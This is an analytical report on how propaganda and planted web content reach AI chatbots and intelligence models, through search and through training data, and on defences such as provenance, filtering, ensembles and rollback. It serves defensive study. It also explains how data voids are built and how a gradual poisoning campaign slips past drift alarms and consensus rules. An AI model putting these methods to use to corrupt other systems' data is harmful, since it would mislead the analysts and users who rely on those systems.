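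That is a sensible reading of where the links came from, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, because a successful campaign would also show up mainly on obscure subjects. Alyukov and colleagues make a better argument based on how Pravda works. Its software copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, while a campaign aimed at data voids would presumably concentrate on subjects they hadn't covered. They accept that they can't exclude such a campaign, and that some false answers may simply be hallucinations.

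Their figures give another reason for caution, because nothing connects most of the false answers to Pravda. Gemini repeated false claims in 13.5% of its answers, which works out at 14 of the 21 false answers in the whole audit, but nearly all the links to Pravda came from Copilot. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The links were still not harmless, since a third of the other 30 answers that linked to Pravda presented its version as one side of "conflicting reports".

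Riddle, an online journal about Russia, argues that the two audits are compatible, since propaganda does best on subjects that reputable outlets have ignored. Lawfare, a website about national security law, describes how someone can create such a subject. Pro-Russian outlets repeatedly claimed that Zelenskyy had used stolen Western aid to buy specific luxuries, including a villa in Tuscany and a superyacht. Anyone who looks up Zelenskyy's name with the name of one of these luxuries is likely to find the false story, because reputable outlets had no reason to write about a purchase that never happened.

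### Why neither audit points to training data

The chatbots could search the web, and neither audit measured where their answers came from. One chatbot in NewsGuard's test cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before the audit appeared. Developers stop collecting training data months before they release a model, so that article almost certainly came from a search.

NewsGuard's wording is inconsistent. In its opening sentence, it accuses the network of infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", but it later discusses saturating their training data. Press reports adopted the more alarming training-data version. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) said the articles had entered the bots' training data, a claim NewsGuard had not tested.

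To test the training route, someone would have to switch search off and compare a model trained before the stories existed with a similar one trained afterwards. Even then, a false answer might have come from an outlet that Pravda copies. The later discovery of Pravda pages in Common Crawl makes the training route more plausible for newer models, but it doesn't show what caused the answers of March 2025.

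Planted pages do get into the answers of chatbots that search the web. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) set up 56 data voids and published a single page for each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the subjects in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page turned up in 31% of answers, and in 42% when it was on an established website or when the researchers had submitted a new site to search engines. These figures include pages that a chatbot cited with a warning and a few that it merely listed. But only 27% of the answers that used or cited a planted page included a warning about it. Asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly.

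The researchers assumed that the user had already heard the planted term and was searching for it, which favors the attacker. They built their voids using five strategies Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd identified in search engines. An attacker can invent a term, take over one that others have stopped using, exploit two rival names for the same thing, or supply answers to a loaded question that serious sources avoid. The fifth strategy is to publish during breaking news, before reliable reports exist. After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, people searching for the town's name found posts that falsely blamed left-wing groups. Intelligence analysts often work on events in the first hours after they happen, so they probably encounter this kind of void most often.

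### Later audits

Results in newer tests vary widely with the chatbot and the question. The Insider reports that in a 2025 audit by ISD, 18% of answers cited Russian state media or sites linked to Russian intelligence or disinformation. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for openly manipulative ones. It was 28.5% for questions about conscription in Ukraine and attitudes to NATO, and 10% or less for those about war crimes and refugees.

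NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes the most careful of the 2026 tests, an experiment with NewsGuard based on 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Unlike the earlier tests, it also checked ordinary search engines. In July, NewsGuard put 30 questions in English to six chatbots with web access. About three-quarters of the answers debunked the story. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russian shells had damaged, every chatbot rejected the premise.

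The chatbots failed less often than the first page of search results. The AI summaries above those results failed most often, although Google's did much better than Bing's. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the supposed failures still gave useful context.

Chatbots may well have improved since March 2025, when NewsGuard scored 48% of answers as debunking, but the newer figure of three-quarters isn't directly comparable. The new test used fewer chatbots and different stories, and it left out the prompts that imitated a propagandist.

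NPR also found that Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones, which fits the search explanation. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data.

Results for the French company Mistral are worse, and closer to military use. *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a test in which the Institute of the Estonian Language put 75 questions in three languages to 60 models. All four Mistral models scored below 40% at recognising Kremlin claims, and at least 12 of their answers referred to outlets under sanctions, such as RT and Sputnik. In April 2026, NewsGuard had found that Mistral's chatbot repeated false claims from Russia, Iran and China half the time in English and 57% of the time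 in French. NewsGuard named Pravda as the likely source, but again did not separate the effect of search from that of training.

The French government signed an agreement with Mistral in 2026 to bring its technology into the armed forces, but French soldiers might not get the same answers as the public. A military version might have no web search, or might search only approved documents, and then we could infer little about it from the public chatbot's results. But if the weakness is in the trained parameters, the military version would have it too.

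### When planted content did reach a system

The oldest well-known case is Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users sent it racist and abusive messages, and within a day it was posting similar ones, so Microsoft took it down. The company blamed a coordinated attack by a small group. Users had found that Tay would repeat whatever they told it to, and some of its worst posts were produced this way. It is unclear how much of the rest came from learning on users' messages, so Tay is firm evidence of manipulation through live interaction but weaker evidence of poisoning. A service that trains on stored posts could at least check them before they had any effect.

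A case involving VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload suspicious files, is a closer match for an intelligence pipeline. Security companies use the uploads to build their own detection models. The American non-profit MITRE describes the case in ATLAS, its public collection of attacks on AI systems. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Somebody had used a tool to turn one sample into many slightly different files and uploaded them all. Some of the files could not run, but several companies' software still labelled them as that ransomware.

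As with the lorry photographs, an outsider supplied the material and other people's software labelled it. The false examples entered data that companies use to train detectors, so this is a real case of contaminated training data. The ATLAS account doesn't measure how much worse any detector became, and nobody has established who uploaded the files or whether they meant to damage a model. They may have been testing their tool.

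A Reddit group has had the clearest recent success. Gray (2026) reports in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* that the group began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. She calls it r/poison, while most other accounts call it r/poisonai. Its members made up a story that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. A site posing as a local news station, WKNA49, published the story, and in June users of the search engine DuckDuckGo saw an AI summary stating that Trump had died on the 7th of that month.

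According to the AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo Search Assist Reportedly Falsely Claimed Donald Trump and JD Vance Died* (2026), the summary cited the WKNA49 article next to an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said somebody had "deliberately tricked" its software, and it corrected the answer.

*DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) rightly suggests that if false content misleads the models DuckDuckGo gets from other companies, its answers will be wrong too. In this case, though, the error probably came from a page retrieved by search rather than from the models' training. The summary gave a date less than three weeks old and cited the page it came from, and DuckDuckGo could fix it without retraining another company's model. The false story worked even though Trump is so heavily covered, because almost nobody else had written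 about Trump and rabies, and a search for those terms had little else to find.

Another case often mistaken for poisoning comes from Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data*, which quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini and other leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the post's title, the chatbots must have found the page through search, because no developer collects a page, trains a large model on it and releases the model in a day.

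Companies use the same method to sell products. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, moderators of a biohacking forum say that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments have been posting disguised advertisements there so that chatbots will pick them up. Reddit licenses its users' posts to AI developers, so these advertisements could also end up in training data, but they can affect chatbots' answers before that happens.

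Poison Fountain, by contrast, is a public attempt to poison models through their training data. Its anonymous organisers, who described themselves as AI industry insiders, launched it in January 2026 and asked website owners to direct AI crawlers to a supply of corrupted text, much of it computer code containing subtle mistakes. At launch they offered no evidence that any model had been trained on the text or damaged by it, and outsiders can't check this for commercial models. Developers have the same advantage as they did against Nightshade, since anyone can collect samples of the corrupted text and train a filter on them.

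### Who says they want to do it

Intent is easier to document than effect. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, John Mark Dougan, a fugitive from the United States who produces propaganda for Russia, said that by promoting Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". He spoke of affecting future AI, which suggests he meant influencing how models are trained. But he also complained that no good model existed for amplifying Russian news and called for training one "from the Russian perspective", which could simply mean building a Russian model. NewsGuard also quotes Vladimir Putin complaining in 2023 that Western models ignore Russian culture, but he proposed spending more on Russian AI research and didn't mention corrupting other models.

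Pravda's tiny audience is better evidence. One of its main English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month, compared with an estimated 14.4 million for RT, and its accounts on X had 23 followers on average. Publishing millions of articles for so few people makes sense if the articles are meant for machines, but it would also make sense if funders judged the operators by how many articles they published. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and a claim to have changed the world's AI would help with that even if it were false.

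Armed forces have a growing reason to corrupt their opponents' data, because more of their opponents' decisions depend on software that analyses it. Bresnick and Probasco point out that the American military has used Maven for targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran, while Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own AI systems for military decisions. Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. These examples don't show that any military has a programme to corrupt such data.

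The idea has precedents in Russian military thought. From the 1960s, the Soviet psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre and others developed a theory called reflexive control, which means giving opponents selected information so that they freely choose what you want. The theory was about commanders, and planting false reports for an enemy's newspapers or radio monitors would fit it. Applying it to a model's training data is a natural extension, but it is an inference from the theory.

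The U.S. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president until 2021, warned that small manipulations of a dataset could have large effects on an AI system. It was mainly worried about American systems. Two law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, asked whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI.

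In *Attacking Big Data*, a Lieber Institute summary of their chapter in a 2024 book, Corn and Jensen say that a state could often poison another state's data lawfully. They think data poisoning is unlikely to count as a use of force, which the UN Charter prohibits with few exceptions. It could still break the rule against intervention in another state's affairs if it is coercive and concerns matters that state is entitled to decide for itself. In their view, this depends on the intended outcome, not on the act of corrupting data or whether the data are public or private. An operation meant to dictate China's actions might be unlawful, while one that only slowed its research might not be. They say that they are not recommending such operations and that there is little state practice to judge by.

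That reasoning was about sabotage of AI development, but it seems to apply at least as well to misleading an intelligence model with false posts, since that involves no break-in. A false report about a deserted air base is hard to see as coercion. The law is even more permissive during an armed conflict. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions lists misinformation among the ruses that armies may use, alongside camouflage and decoys. The law is therefore unlikely to stop a government from planting false posts.

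### What silence about intelligence models tells us

These incidents affected chatbots, a search engine and antivirus companies, but no model at an intelligence service. Either nobody has poisoned an intelligence service's model through public content, or somebody has and the service kept it secret or never noticed.

The silence itself does little to decide between the two. Suppose that before looking for public cases, someone thinks there is a probability *P* that such an attack has succeeded, and that a successful attack would have become public with probability *h*. After finding no public case, they should lower their estimate to

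*P*(1 − *h*) / (1 − *Ph*)

If *P* is 50%, it falls to 29% when *h* is 60%, but only to 49% when *h* is 5%.

For intelligence models, *h* is probably small. A service that admitted its model had been poisoned would be telling the attacker that the attack had worked and which sources it collects. Services do sometimes confirm intrusions into their systems, as the CIA and ODNI did in November 2026. But unlike an intrusion, a planted post that a service collects in the normal way leaves nothing unusual in the network's logs. If the model then gives a wrong answer about a minor port, staff may assume it is an ordinary model mistake.

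There are stronger reasons than the lack of reported cases to doubt that this poisoning happens often. An attacker has to guess what the service collects and wait for a new model, and never sees the result. Misleading a search tool or a human analyst gets results within days and can take little effort, as the hot-dog page and the rabies story show. The search for purchased domains in civilian image datasets also found no attack, though it could have missed a small one.

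It therefore seems somewhat more likely that deliberate, targeted attacks on a service's own training data have rarely or never worked than that they work and stay hidden. But a service that uses a commercial developer's model may well have inherited some of the state-media slant that Waight and colleagues describe, even though no one was targeting the service.

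## How can a service that must learn from the open web protect its models?

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security* (2025), which gives advice on protecting training data. Its intended readers include the owners of US national security systems, according to the web edition from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025).

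### What the agencies recommend

The agencies' advice depends on who has checked the data. For curated datasets, such as LAION's lists of pictures, maintainers should publish a hash of every file, and developers should discard any file that doesn't match its hash. Maintainers should also fetch the files again periodically and certify, as far as they can, that the dataset was clean on release. For collected datasets, such as Wikipedia dumps, developers should use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified.

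Crawled web pages are the hardest case, because no curator has reviewed them and there is no original version to hash. The agencies recommend relying on consensus, such as accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check crawled data not to use it until "some sort of trust infrastructure" exists.

A service that buys a base model should ask the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data, although this doesn't cover compromised data that nobody has discovered yet. A developer could honestly have certified a model trained on Pravda's pages in 2023, because VIGINUM didn't expose the network until February 2024. The agencies admit that filtering data at this scale is "a best-effort endeavor" and that they can't prescribe exact methods.

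The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) followed with broader advice on AI supply chains in October 2025. It expanded that advice in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries, including South Korea's National Intelligence Service. The main additions, listed in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), cover quarantining outside data and testing how models perform. In the expanded advice, the agencies also state that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but they describe no case.

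Both sets of advice tell organisations to prefer trusted sources. An open-source intelligence service often can't, because an anonymous channel may be the only source on a militia, and the service also has to read hostile governments' media. It therefore has to rely more on the later steps of its pipeline.

### Saving the content and its history

Saving a full copy of every item at collection, including pictures, prevents split-view poisoning but doesn't help with posts that were false from the start. *AI Data Security* recommends storing each changed version as a new entry in a digitally signed database, and cancelling a training run if the database fails its certificate check. The main drawback is the storage needed, especially for video. The Australian advice is to keep outside data on isolated systems until automated tests have scanned it. This quarantine adds some delay, but analysts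 could presumably read the posts there in the meantime.

Provenance is the record of where an item came from and what happened to it. For the lorry photograph, it would include the account, the address, the time, who or what supplied the label, and every model version trained on it. The record doesn't block anything, but it lets staff find everything the account affected once somebody shows that the account was fake. Pseudo-labels and model-written summaries need links to their sources too.

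Signed provenance records called content credentials can show who made a picture and how they edited it. The agencies point out that the records don't show whether the content is true. Requiring credentials would also exclude people in a war zone who have good reason to stay anonymous.

The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) recommends a "Know Your Supplier" approach for bought data. A service that buys social media feeds could ask its vendors how they obtain posts and what they do about fake accounts, though the answers would be hard to check.

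### Separating comments and comparing crawls

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues propose removing comments before training or filtering them separately, so that planted comments don't get through just because the rest of the page does. They also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They didn't test either idea.

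Comments should be fairly easy to recognise on most sites, because WordPress runs 85% of the pages where the researchers found them. But removing comments does nothing about articles on an operator's own website. An intelligence service also loses more by removing them than a commercial developer does, since a resident's comment that a bridge is closed may be more useful than the article itself. The service could keep comments for analysts but leave them out of training.

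Graf and colleagues' third untested proposal is to compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat pages with new comments as riskier. This could reveal a campaign that posts on thousands of old pages within a few weeks. However, honest readers also comment between crawls, and the comparison would miss a planted comment already in the first copy. The service would also have to keep at least two copies of each page and wait for the second before training.

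### Reading hostile media without training on it

Once investigators have exposed a network, a service can block its addresses. DFRLab recommends searching archives such as Common Crawl for this kind of material and filtering it out before training the next model. A block list misses new sites and copies on other sites. Such copies made up most of the Chinese state-media text that Waight and colleagues found.

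Blocking also conflicts with the service's job. Analysts who follow the war in Ukraine need to read RT and the Pravda sites, if only to know what the Kremlin wants people to believe. The service could keep these articles in its archive and search index, and mark each one to be left out of the training set.

Whether to leave RT articles out of the training data depends on the type of model. A text classifier learns to predict the label that staff gave an article, such as "Russian state media, claim about biological laboratories". Training on RT articles makes the classifier better at recognising them, and as long as the labels are right, it doesn't learn that their claims are true. A language model in pretraining learns to produce the text of the articles, so they can change the text it generates about Ukraine.

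Excluding state media would leave even a language model with much less to learn from in languages such as Uyghur, where these outlets supply a large share of the available text. Automatic filters can create similar gaps by accident. *TraceGuard* (2026), which describes a filter for poisoned pictures and text, warns that such filters may remove legitimate examples from some sources more often than from others. It adds that removing an example doesn't prove that its contributor meant harm.

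Another option is to train on the articles but put the publisher's name in front of each one. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, a model trained without such labels tends to learn an average over the sources *s*:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*s* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*)

If a state outlet writes most of the text on a subject, its version dominates this average. With source labels, the model could learn *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*) for each source, and an analyst could ask for RT's version separately from everyone else's. The separation might be incomplete because all the sources share the same parameters, and unidentified copies of RT's text would have the wrong label. A service could test the separation by asking the same questions under each label and seeing whether RT's claims appear under other labels.

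For models that write text, it is probably safer to leave content from known propaganda networks out of the training data but keep it searchable. Retrieval can also bring propaganda into an answer, so the service would still have to show analysts where each retrieved claim came from.

### When one operator runs many sources

The consensus rule assumes that an attacker can't easily control many websites. But a rule that counted websites could have accepted the unsupported report about Zelenskyy that 20 Pravda sites and nine Telegram channels posted.

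The service needs to count operators instead of outlets. In the earlier example about departing aircraft, counting the 29 outlets separately would make the departure look practically certain, while counting them as one source would leave its probability at 25%.

To work out which sources belong together, investigators look for shared registration details, nearly identical posts and links to the same original. *Turning OSINV inside the machine* (Di Salvo, 2026) describes how open-source investigators now study bot networks and generative AI systems as well as documenting war crimes. Their findings could help a service group its sources, but a careful operator can avoid obvious connections. Grouping can also wrongly link independent sources, such as genuine witnesses to an explosion who all post within minutes of each other.

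Requiring agreement also removes true reports, mostly from places where few people post. Suppose the service accepts an event only if three independent people report it, and the number who do so follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, with an average of λ. The share of genuine events that pass is

1 − e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2)

If a service accepts only events reported by at least three accounts that look unrelated, 99.7% of events pass in a city where ten people report each event on average, but only 19% pass near a remote air base where the average is 1.5. An outsider who controls three such accounts could get false reports through every time, so the rule could increase the planted share of the reports that pass. It would be better to weight reports in training by how well they agree with others, and still show analysts the single-source reports.

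### Searching the data before training

An audit like DFRLab's looks for known propaganda, so it starts with a list of sites or texts. Planted content that nobody has identified is much harder to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three detectors of unusual text, and a language model that judged quality, on a collection of maths problems with 100 planted examples among 5,040 clean ones. Most versions of these methods found none of the planted examples.

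The best detector had an F1 score of 0.378, where F1 is

2 × (planted items found) / (items flagged + items planted)

The researchers set the detectors to flag about as many items as they had planted, so this score means the best detector found roughly four in ten of the planted items. Those items were meant to extract private data from a model, and false posts about a port might be easier or harder to find. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports other fine-tuning experiments in which filters stopped ordinary poisoning, but none of 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped a subtler kind. Tests of the finished model sometimes detected this subtler poisoning.

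False alarms are a further problem at web scale. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls data auditing "significantly underdeveloped" and says that many filters with good results in controlled tests become impractical because they throw away too much clean data. If a share π of the data is planted, and a filter catches a share *t* of planted items but also flags a share *f* of clean ones, the share of flagged items that are really planted is

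*t*π / (*t*π + *f*(1 − π))

A filter with *t* at 90% and *f* at 1%, applied to a billion web pages with 250 planted documents among them, would flag 225 of those documents and about ten million clean pages. At the peak of the invented air base campaign, with 500 planted posts and 100,000 others, the same filter would flag 450 planted posts and 1,000 clean ones. Staff could read all 1,450 flagged posts in a few days. A service can therefore audit its own small collections much more thoroughly than a developer can audit pretraining data.

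Even an excellent filter might not stop an operator who publishes enough. *AI Integrity* considers a hypothetical filter that catches 99.9% of planted documents. An operator would need to get 250,000 documents to this filter for 250 to pass through. The Pravda network publishes that many articles in two weeks, though Common Crawl has archived only a small part of the network's output.

The agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the planted examples. To correct what a model has learned about the air base, the new data would have to be about the air base. Extra data might do little against backdoors, because the number of documents needed to plant one doesn't rise much as training sets grow. The agencies suggest generating extra data quickly by making artificial variations of existing examples, but this would multiply the planted posts too unless staff had already identified them.

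### Testing each new version

*AI Data Security* calls for new tests whenever new data enters a model. It also offers a rule of thumb for interpreting the results, which is that slow changes in performance probably come from ordinary drift in the data and abrupt ones from an attack. The air base campaign would fool that rule. If the model's probability that the base is empty equals the planted share of posts about it, as in the simplified example, it rises gradually:

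| Round | Probability of "empty" | Points above previous version | Points above last clean version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 20% | 9 | 20 |
| 3 | 27% | 7 | 27 |
| 4 | 33% | 6 | 33 |

An alarm set at 15 points would never go off if the service compared each version of the model only with the one before. If it also compared each version with a fixed older one, the alarm would go off in round 2. A real evacuation could also set it off, so staff should respond to an alarm by reading the new posts about the base rather than automatically rejecting the model.

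A general accuracy test would probably miss the change. If one of its 1,000 questions concerns the base, a wrong answer lowers the score by 0.1 percentage points, whereas chance alone typically moves a score of 90% by about one point. The service needs a separate set of questions for each subject relevant to its work, with answers that people have checked. According to the Australian advice, a comparison is worthless if the reference data are also poisoned, so those answers shouldn't come from the same feeds as the training posts. Staff would also have to update the answers as the world changes, which is probably the largest burden of this defence.

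Both sets of advice also recommend ensembles, in which several models train on different parts of the data and staff compare their answers. Splitting the air base posts at random between five models would achieve little, because each would get about 100 planted posts and 200 genuine ones, and the planted share would still be a third. If the service grouped the accounts correctly, splitting the posts by source could concentrate the planted ones in one model, whose answers would then differ from those of the others. According to the Australian advice, ensembles take more resources and may not be practical for lower-risk systems.

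### Going back to an earlier version

The Australian advice also recommends a registry of model versions that staff have tested and approved. If a new version goes wrong, the service can return to one of these while it investigates.

The service has to keep old versions of its models long enough to have one from before the poisoning. If staff discover the air base campaign in round 6, the models from all six rounds will have trained on planted posts. The last clean model will be six months old and have no information about events since then. With an archive and provenance records, the service could instead train a new model on recent posts, leaving out those from the fake accounts. After going back to an old model, staff would still have to restore the local accounts that the collection software dropped because of a poisoned model's output, and correct summaries already filed.

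This is practical for a small model that the service trained itself. If the planted text was in a base model's pretraining data, the service depends on the developer. Ordinary tuning removed some, but not all, of the planted effects described earlier, so it is too strong to say in general, as DFRLab does, that the only remedy for such a model is a complete and very expensive retraining.

### Would an analyst notice?

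Analysts are more likely to catch a false statement than a missing report. If a summary says that the aircraft have left and links to its source, a sceptical reader can open the link and see that the source is one anonymous channel. But if a classifier has marked genuine reports as irrelevant, analysts see nothing to make them suspicious. In *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, Watson (2026) similarly argues that, in military decisions, algorithms increasingly determine what information people see before they exercise any judgement.

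*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that mistakes by such systems can lead to misidentified targets even when a human is formally in control. It recommends training operators and commanders and setting reliability standards. Training may help, but Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) found "scant evidence" that the Pentagon was trying to keep users of its AI tools sharp or monitoring how the tools affected them. A former senior military official suggested that the rush to deploy models might be the reason.

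One cheap precaution is to have analysts read a random sample of what the model discards. Suppose it discards 10,000 posts a month, of which 250 are genuine reports from the air base. The chance that a sample of *n* posts contains at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − 250/10,000)^*n*

which is 92% for a sample of 100. If the model hid only 25 reports, the chance would fall to 22%. The analyst would still have to recognise the report as important, which is easier for someone who knows the region.

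### Checking against satellites and secret sources

Someone who posts online can't change what a satellite records, so an independent image of the air base is a good test of a claim that it is empty. The American military already brings suitable material together in Maven, which draws on satellites, data brokers and the military's own drones and sensors as well as social media, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. That doesn't show whether anyone uses the sensors to check what models have learned from posts.

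The checks need to be independent of the model. If a poisoned model's output wrongly shows no activity at a base and is also used to direct satellites, the service will not collect the images that would reveal the error. The service could avoid this by checking a random sample of the model's claims each month and keeping the confirmed answers as test questions for later versions. Classified reports could serve the same purpose, unless their sources were repeating claims from social media platforms such as Telegram.

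Satellite time and analysts' time are limited, so a service could check only a small fraction of its models' output. If it used secret reports in a test, it would also have to keep the test and its results on a secure network, because *AI Data Security* advises that a system's output should generally have the same classification as its input.

Satellites and drones are best at checking physical facts, such as whether aircraft are parked in the open, but an air force can hide aircraft in hangars or put out decoys. Sensors reveal little about whether a government is popular or a militia is losing support, the kinds of political questions on which state media changed models' answers. A service can ask informants and regional experts, but they may disagree, and some of them read the same state media that the model learned from.
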